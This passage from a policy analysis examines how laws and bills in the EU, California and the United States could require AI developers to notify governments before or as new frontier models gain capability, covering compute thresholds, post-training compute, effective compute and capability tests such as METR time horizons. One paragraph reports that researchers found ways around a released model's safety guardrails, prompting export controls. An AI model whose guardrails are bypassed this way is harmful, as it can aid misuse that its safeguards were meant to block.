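Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute suggests that these reports are not mandatory for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer is partly forward-looking, since it covers a company that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. California uses that intention only to decide which companies the law covers, but a drafter could also base an advance notice duty on it.

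The law requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework must cover internal deployment as well as public release. The framework addresses catastrophic risk, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* summarises as outcomes that could lead to more than fifty deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. The company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has reached that point.

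Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law also calls for reports on such risk. Whether California learns of a model in time depends on when the next summary is due. Mythos Preview spent at least six weeks in internal use before its announcement. If a company starts using a model at a random point in a thirteen-week reporting cycle, there is a 46% chance (6 ÷ 13) that the next summary is due within six weeks. California also lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer explains it in writing. Because the summary covers only assessments already made, it leaves out any model that the company hasn't yet assessed.

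Incident reports come later still, within fifteen days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep their ownership and business filings current, which gives each state a register of companies but no information about models. Illinois also requires independent audits.

California may extend its law through the Assure Act, a bill that would bring more companies under the state's rules and apply those rules to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Rules that cover development could at least start to apply before a company has a product to release.

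### The American notice duty that lapsed

The United States came closest to textbook advance notice in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

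In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or that they planned to start within six months. The bureau could then have sent questions, which companies would have had thirty days to answer.

Under this design, a company that planned a run well in advance would have first reported it in a quarterly notice roughly three to six months before the run started. The proposal also counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. But the 10^26 figure applied to a single run, so a later round of reinforcement learning with 10^25 operations would not have needed its own notice, and better tools would not have needed any. The imaginary model, with its planned run of 8 × 10^25, would not have been covered.

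President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized its rule. The revocation shows that a duty based on an executive order lasts only as long as presidents keep the order in place.

### Voluntary testing, an accord and a deadline for auditors

The federal government's next formal step, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, came after Mythos. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order created a voluntary framework for national security testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. The National Security Agency leads the programme, which evaluates models' offensive cyber capabilities. The relevant event is public release, since companies share their models with the government before then. Companies may decline to take part, so no event creates a duty.

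Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used compulsion anyway. It applied export controls to Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, and barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access. Bullock explains that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public entirely. According to Mills, the government acted because researchers had found ways around the model's safety guardrails. Bullock thinks the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise with legal powers not designed for AI. Even if the decision was right, that is a bad way to make it. Notice some weeks before release would have given officials time to look for the weakness while the model was still private, though they might not have found it.

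By October the voluntary scheme had become what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. Conner points out that the administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered. Nobody outside the scheme can therefore tell whether a model must be tested again if reinforcement learning or better tools improve it after its first test.

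The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an order the president signed the same day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The president called it "morally binding". The pact formalises self-regulation and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

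*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has since set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. An auditor working inside the company might well notice a jump in capability that no compute count would show. But hiring an auditor does not itself inform the government, and whether it hears about the jump depends on what the auditor must report and how quickly.

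### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in which event triggers government involvement.

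Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), after reworking an earlier discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) largely follows the state laws. A developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations. If the deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer must instead send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, again no later than deployment.

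Unlike California's law, the July text defines a substantial modification, though oddly. The term means a significant change in how a company deploys the model, such as adding a feature, allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Connecting powerful tools could qualify as adding a feature. A long round of reinforcement learning might not qualify if the company only put the improved weights behind the same product. The improved weights could arguably count as a new model, but the bill doesn't specify where a modified model ends and a new one begins. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, so the effective trigger would come from regulation.

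The same phrase appears in the bill's compute count, which includes operations from the original training run and from later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), shortens this to the original run and any subsequent substantial modification. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, the shorter wording would seem to leave out most reinforcement learning, since training a model is not a change in how a company deploys it. The bill's longer wording is much safer.

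A bigger problem is that the July text would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review the figure at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same ability would take one thirty-sixth of the compute after two years, but the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

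Like California, the July text requires summaries on internal use every three months. It makes one useful change, which is that the Under Secretary must agree to any different schedule a large developer proposes. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For companies above $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures, a licensed outside auditor would also report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, covering both internal use and released models. Incident reports are due within 72 hours.

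One provision does apply before development. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, so the Under Secretary would not learn from it that a new model existed.

Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor of Trahan's revised version, though the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It also drops the July version's priority over state law, which would have displaced new state rules on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

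Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. Because the developer would have to apply for approval, the government would learn of a model before the public could use it. But the duty is tied to release, so a company could use the model internally for months before applying. The bill would cover later improvements only if a changed model needs fresh approval. If it doesn't, a company could get a modest version approved and then improve it without applying again.

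The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. For Mythos Preview, SAFE's testing would have come before internal use began, and MONITOR's approval would have come at the end of internal use, at least six weeks later. Evaluators working on the premises might also notice a jump in capability between two formal tests, which no published report or application would show.

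SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly regulates the pace of improvement. It would let CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to state and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A company under such a limit would have to measure its models repeatedly, and a gain from reinforcement learning would count as much as one from pretraining. Such limits go much further than notice, but a drafter who wanted only notice could use the same measurement and require a report when growth exceeds a stated rate.

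The sponsors had published an outline on 19 November, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the proposal as a floor that states may build on. The proposal's main practical weakness is that most measures would start eighteen months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once. If the bill were enacted on 1 January 2027, those delayed measures would begin in July 2028.

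Other proposals are at an earlier stage or address a different need. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for developers and a power to block releases but had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research themselves, which would put the monitoring duty on the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

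### Advance notice and its neighbours

The table sorts these laws and bills by when in a model's life a duty starts. The last column covers a jump in capability after pretraining, through more training or better tools.

| Kind of duty | Instrument | What starts it | When, and who learns | Would a later jump start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Training compute passes 10^25, or it becomes known that it will | Within two weeks; the Commission | Only if added training takes the model over the line |
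| Advance notice | 2023 US order and 2024 proposed rule (order revoked, rule never final) | A current or planned run above 10^26 | Under the rule, quarterly, looking six months ahead; the Commerce Department | Only if the later run is itself that large |
| Voluntary testing | June 2026 US order | A company agrees to share a model | Before public release; federal agencies | Unclear, since the framework is unpublished |
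| Testing before use | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Planned internal or external deployment | Before deployment; government evaluators | If the changed model counts as a new deployment |
| Approval | MONITOR Act (bill) | Planned release | Before release; the new regulator | If the changed model needs fresh approval |
| Publication at release | California, New York and Illinois laws; FRONTIER Act (July text) | Release of a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 | Before or at release; the public | If the company releases the change and it counts as substantial |
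| Standing duty | California's internal-use summaries; FRONTIER Act (July text) | The calendar | Every three months, or on another schedule; a state office or the Under Secretary | No, but the next summary may cover it |
| Standing duty | White House deadline for auditors | A fixed date, 31 December 2026 | The company hires an auditor | No |
| Incident report | State laws; FRONTIER Act (July text) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or fifteen days in California; the authorities | No, only an incident would |

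## Counting the computing power used after pretraining

The smallest change to these laws would keep compute as the trigger but properly count the compute used in later stages of training. Reinforcement learning runs on the same expensive chips as pretraining, so developers have to budget for it and can count the operations.

A law can add the computing power used in post-training to a cumulative total and require the developer to give notice when that total exceeds a threshold. The EU and California already count this way. A law can also set a separate threshold for post-training, regardless of the size of the pretraining run. Or it can require new notice after a relative increase, for example when later training adds a third to the original total.

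The best-known separate threshold for post-training comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. The lower figure is meant for models that exist when the treaty takes effect. The weights of many such models are public, so governments can't stop people from using them but could stop large modifications.

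In the treaty, 10^23 operations is therefore the threshold for a ban. The duty to report before starting begins at 10^22 operations, which sixteen high-end chips can perform in about a week. This duty applies to every kind of training run, and inspectors must approve each run. A drafter who uses 10^23 as a trigger for notice is taking the number from a much stricter scheme.

### What the European Commission counts

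All three designs need a rule for which operations to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rule in use. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular every operation that directly updates the weights.

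The developer also counts the operations spent generating synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model, if the public can't get that data. This includes operations spent on data it throws away. If a company generates a hundred answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the operations for all hundred.

Reinforcement learning falls under both rules, because its training passes update the weights and the attempts it learns from are private synthetic data. The developer may leave out the operations used to train a reward model, a second model that scores the attempts. The guidelines don't specifically address the operations used to run the reward model, though the general rule seems to include them.

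Including the computing power used to generate attempts can greatly increase the total. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would have left out more than 99% of the operations. But some post-training uses far less computing power than pretraining. For Tülu 405B, an open model, one round of training on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for pretraining.

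Erben and colleagues would have left out the computing power used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, because they considered it much like any other dataset. The Commission includes it when the data is private, since a recital of the AI Act names synthetic data generation as part of training. The Commission's choice is better for a notice duty, because otherwise a developer could run most of its reinforcement learning as a separate data project and count only the short training stage at the end.

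The Commission lets developers exclude safety tests, failed experiments, and research that helps only through what the staff learned from it. In distillation, they can also exclude the training of the larger "teacher" model. Suppose a teacher with 2 × 10^11 active parameters (weights that take part in processing each word fragment) generates 5 × 10^12 fragments of text, and the developer trains a student a tenth of its size on them. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 operations and training the student takes 6 × 10^23. The total of 2.6 × 10^24 is far below the EU's threshold, even though the student may have gained much of the teacher's capability. If the developer then published the text, it could also exclude the computation used to generate it, leaving only 6 × 10^23.

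### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A long round of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require a second notice under the Act.

The one exception applies when the Commission has accepted a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. That developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. For example, a developer that had argued its model was weak would have to notify again if reinforcement learning made it strong. Oddly, a developer that never claimed an exemption has no such duty.

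Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. It then has its own duty to notify if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. A third of the original compute therefore corresponds to roughly a third of the original data, whatever the model's size. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

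If the second company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the fallback for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The rule wasn't written for a developer's own later training, but a legislature could easily extend it. A developer would then have to notify the government again when it planned to increase the computing power used to train a model by more than a third.

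### One model under each design

Take a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters (N) and 3 × 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, of pretraining text (D). Running the model forward over one token takes about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, so training costs 6N per token. Pretraining therefore takes

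6 × N × D = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 5 × 10^12 tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Each token takes 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on, or 8N in all, which is 1.6 × 10^12 operations. This stage adds 8 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 4.4 × 10^25.

| Design | Where the line is | What the example reaches | Does the reinforcement learning start a notice? |
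|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total, American level | 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Cumulative total, EU level | 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | No, pretraining had already passed the line |
| Separate threshold, MIRI's figure | 10^23 | 8 × 10^24 | Yes, about eighty times over |
| Relative increase of one third | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 (22% of pretraining) | No |
| The EU's fallback for another company | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |

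To pass the one-third line, the developer would need 7.5 × 10^12 tokens of reinforcement learning, 50% more than planned. To reach 10^26, it would need 4 × 10^13 tokens, eight times the planned number. It would pass MIRI's figure after only about 6 × 10^10 tokens, a little over 1% of the planned stage. The last row of the table shows a strange result, in which a second company that did exactly this training would have to notify the government if it didn't know how much compute the original took, but not if it did.

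The arithmetic omits the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues found that this work added only about 6% to the total for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but reasoning attempts can be much longer. The example also assumes that the developer trains once on every token the model writes. If it trained on only a fifth of them, the stage would take 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or 9% of pretraining. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each attempt for comparison, which would bring the stage to 10^25 operations, or 28% of pretraining, still less than a third.

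DeepSeek's R1 is a real case much like this one. The Chinese company made R1, one of the first strong reasoning models, by training its V3 model further with reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20% of R1's total compute went to post-training, which is a quarter of the amount used for pretraining. Scher and colleagues give rounded totals of 3 × 10^24 for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, which would make the added compute a third of V3's total. So even for an unusually well-documented model, outsiders can't tell whether a one-third rule would have applied. Both totals are less than half of the EU's 10^25 threshold, although Scher and colleagues describe R1 as close to the frontier.

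### How a fixed line ages

A fixed computing threshold also covers less each year, because better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t operations after t years.

At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the requirement falls below 10^25 after about fifteen months. The model in the example, at 4.4 × 10^25, could have that ability in less than six months. If a legislature meant its threshold to cover a particular level of ability and spent a year passing the bill, the threshold would be six times too high on the day it took effect.

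The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, and at that rate the fall to 10^25 takes about 25 months. They also point out that progress is uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A review every two years could come much too late after a discovery like that.

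### Too many models, and some of the wrong ones

Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but the number of models above even a fixed threshold is likely to grow quickly because companies keep building larger clusters of chips.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected total spending on training compute and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals). In April 2025, when the paper was written, the counts were about thirty and two. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, it forecast 61 in its low scenario and 528 in its high scenario.

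Both forecasts extrapolate from outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggests that such estimates can be much too high. The forecasts may also underestimate the number of notices, because a law that required a new notice after each large round of post-training would produce more notices than models. Epoch AI, for example, counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because they share a pretraining run.

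For an authority with a small staff, this is a reason to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended moving the EU's threshold up to 10^26, because 10^25 would include many models of earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted it to cover only the ten or twenty most advanced models. But efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold. Changing one number can't solve both problems, because a wasteful training run and an efficient one can use the same amount of computing power.

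Suppose that two years from now, efficiency has improved thirty-six-fold. One company trains a model with today's methods and 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Another uses the newest methods and 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to match what would take 7.2 × 10^26 today. Under a threshold of 10^26, only the first company has to notify the government, even though the second company's model is much stronger. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover the second company, but also everyone who had used that many operations to train a mediocre model.

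A threshold tied to the largest training run keeps the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. But the authority would have to know the size of the largest run, and companies would have a reason to time their disclosures to move the threshold. The threshold would also rise as the largest run grew, making it less likely to cover the efficient model. If the largest run reached 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and the second company would still be below it.

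### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to account for efficiency. It multiplies the number of operations used by an estimate of how much more efficient methods have become since a reference date, so that equal amounts of effective compute should give roughly equal ability. For example, a model trained with 4.4 × 10^25 operations one year after that date, using methods six times as efficient, has an effective compute of about 2.6 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 in effective compute would apply to it.

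Anthropic once included a trigger like this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The company had to reassess a model for dangerous capabilities after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The rule, which Anthropic has since dropped, required only internal testing, but a duty to notify government could use the same structure.

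In the worked example, reinforcement learning raised the raw count by a factor of only 1.22. Suppose tests showed that it improved the model as much as using five times as much pretraining compute would have. That factor of five is the compute-equivalent gain, a measure Davidson and colleagues defined. Effective compute would then have risen fivefold, enough to require a reassessment. Even if training runs did not grow, sixfold yearly progress would produce a fourfold rise in effective compute in a little over nine months.

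The six-month clause was a sensible backstop because it required only a calendar and covered improvements that nobody could convert into computing operations. But six months is now long enough for a company to improve, use and release a model like Mythos Preview before the next assessment would be due.

The harder problem is agreeing on the multiplier. Suppose a model is trained with 5 × 10^24 operations two years after the reference date. Its effective compute is 4.5 × 10^25 at threefold yearly progress and 1.8 × 10^26 at sixfold, so whether it crosses a 10^26 threshold depends on which published estimate the developer chooses. The multiplier also differs between large and small training runs and between kinds of task. Companies can't read effective compute directly from their records, so using it loses much of the appeal of counting raw compute.

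The regulator could limit the damage by adjusting the threshold itself. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose keeping a threshold based on raw operations. The regulator would lower it whenever broad capability tests showed that a model had reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Developers would still count raw operations, and only the regulator would need to estimate efficiency. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The regulator would also receive more notices each time it lowered the threshold.

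### Checking a declared count

Regulators currently have to take developers' compute figures largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical check on reported compute in any of them.

An authority could at least ask for the count to be calculated in two ways, and treat a large mismatch between the totals as a warning sign. The first method multiplies parameters by tokens, as in the worked example. The second multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and the share of that speed they achieved. With 10,000 chips running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second each, pretraining in the example would take about 104 days and reinforcement learning about 23.

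A small mismatch between the two methods wouldn't mean much. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In the example, leaving out reinforcement learning would change the total by a factor of only 1.22. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so an estimate could omit the whole stage, which is 18% of the total, and still be accepted. Erben and colleagues also proposed excusing developers from tracking in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a model has passed 10^25, but it would be a serious mistake for noticing a jump in capability after pretraining, because the exempt operations could include everything that caused the jump.

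The remedy is to have developers report each later stage as a separate figure, with its own margin of error. A stage of 8 × 10^24 operations would still be easy to notice with a 30% error. Separate reporting requires more sensitive information, because hardware records alone don't distinguish between kinds of work run on the same chips.

Cloud companies could confirm some of the computing power used after pretraining from billing records they already keep. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has properly tested it against customers who try to hide their training. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because generating attempts closely resembles ordinary use of a model. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside cloud company to ask. Counters built into the chips would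 be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

Developers might also divide or rename their training. Under a separate threshold of 10^23, a company could break the 8 × 10^24 stage into a hundred rounds of 8 × 10^22, none of which would require notice. The law should therefore add together all training on the same weights and any weights derived from them, across companies and suppliers. A relative trigger has a similar weakness if each increase is measured against the previous version. Five successive increases of 20% multiply the total by about 2.5, though no single increase reaches one third. Measuring increases from the total at the last notice solves this problem.

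How a developer labels its work is a problem mainly for rules that treat the stages of training differently. A developer could call reinforcement learning a late part of pretraining, or describe writing training data as research. A cumulative total is the least vulnerable to the first kind of relabeling because it counts operations the same way at every stage. Scher and colleagues apply a blunt rule to models that predate the treaty, classifying any training of them as post-training.

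### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the count is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, so some mistakes are acceptable if a better assessment follows. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, while a compute count can be used before training and doesn't require anyone to predict what might go wrong.

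Evidence also suggests that training compute still limits what a model can do. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared benchmark scores for models trained with different amounts of compute. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given answer length, and longer answers helped less and less beyond a certain point. This suggests that letting a small model think for longer can't give it every ability a developer might want.

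Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about training data. The cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so long, high-quality reasoning is becoming very cheap to produce. A developer can use that reasoning to train a better model of the same size, which then produces better reasoning. Nobody outside the companies can see how far they have taken this. If it works well, each round could take fewer operations while the models kept improving.

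Erben and colleagues recognised in 2025 that compute thresholds would fail if developers kept the same pretrained models and improved them with post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time. OpenAI's reasoning models now seem to fit at least part of that scenario, since o1 and o3 gained so much capability on a nearly unchanged base model. Only OpenAI knows whether those gains took little compute.

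So the defence is valid but limited. A filter should let weak models through, but if it misses a strong model, that model never gets the closer look that was supposed to correct the filter's mistakes.

Of the six tests, counting post-training compute does best on whether developers can know that the duty applies. If the rule on synthetic data is settled, they can work this out from their own plans and logs. Counting this compute can also give government early notice, if the clause applies to planned training. In the example, the developer would have to make a decision about chips before the 23-day stage, and could give notice once it had decided. The warning would be shorter if the developer extended the stage a few days at a time as good results came in.

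Outsiders can roughly check the total computing power used to train a model, but they can hardly check how much a single later stage used. Avoidance is manageable if the law counts the combined computing power of related runs since the last notice. Distillation remains a large gap as long as the computing power used to train the teacher model doesn't count.

The number of unnecessary notices depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. MIRI's threshold of 10^23 would apply to nearly every serious round of training on a large model. That makes sense for a ban, but it would overwhelm an office that only receives notices. A threshold of one third is too high, since it misses the worked example and perhaps DeepSeek-R1. A threshold of a 20% increase over the last notified count, with the added stage counted directly, would cover the example, but it would cover R1 only if the law already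 applied to a model as small as V3.

No trigger set as a fraction of a model's original compute will catch every real jump in capability. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute. The gain was in one narrow skill, and the model was no cause for concern, but a trigger low enough to catch a similar gain in a frontier model would require notice for almost everything its developer did.

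## Giving notice when tests show or forecasts predict a new level of ability

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, so an obvious alternative is to base the trigger on the ability itself. A developer would have to notify the government when a model becomes able, for example, to break into well-defended computer systems without help, or to finish software projects that take a skilled person several weeks. This would apply whether the model gained the ability through an enormous pretraining run, a round of reinforcement learning that used little compute, or distillation, which compute counts largely miss.

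Even a notice sent on the day a test shows that a model can break into computer systems isn't advance notice, because a test can only measure an ability the model already has. By then, thieves can steal the model's weights, and staff may already be using the model.

A drafter can move the notice earlier in three ways, all of which require some way to measure the ability. The drafter can start the duty when the developer reasonably expects a model to reach the level, require tests on checkpoints during training, or tie the duty to a warning level well below the one that worries the government.

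### Levels in company safety frameworks

Some developers' safety frameworks already specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, a developer can have novices simulate the core steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

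Such a test measures something close to the harm that a government cares about, but no standard version exists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework, finds no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI systems speeding up AI development, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. OpenAI's proposal leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be testing. A notice duty could start sooner if it required each developer to report against its own published capability levels, but developers would then write their own triggers and could raise a level as a model approached it.

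Anthropic's framework shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has reached a level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in effect since July 2026. The company meets one of its thresholds when it observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its study of Anthropic, read the public version of that study and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

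*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the study's main estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Because two is well inside that interval, even assessors with extensive access to a company can't say with confidence whether it has crossed a threshold set at exactly double the earlier rate.

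A notice duty can work despite this uncertainty if it covers what developers expect as well as what tests show. A company that warns investors it may be about to reach a level should also warn the government, whether it is a month short of that level or a month past it. The condition about causes is less suitable for a notice duty. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic sped up because it started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. A developer could use an explanation like that to argue for months about the cause of an obvious speed-up, so a notice clause should apply to the speed-up whatever its cause.

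### Time horizons and general indices

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an AI agent can do by itself. METR gives models a large set of mostly software tasks, estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In simplified form, if a person needs time t and the model's horizon is h, the model's chance of success is

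P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Models can also finish some tasks longer than their horizon. With b set to 1 for simplicity, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish one in five tasks that take a person 108 hours. That success rate is high enough to be dangerous if the task is breaking into a power company's network.

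Time horizons are well suited to measuring the gains that a pretraining count misses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and METR's tasks are largely of that kind. Time horizons are a weaker guide to work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A long horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't show that a model could run a research programme.

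The time horizons themselves are also less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace.

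A legislature could therefore tie the duty to growth and require notice each time a developer's best horizon has doubled since its last notice. On the current trend, each leading developer would send three or four notices a year. But doublings aren't all equally significant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time people need. This is reassuring for a trigger set in tens of hours, but new sets of longer tasks would need the same check.

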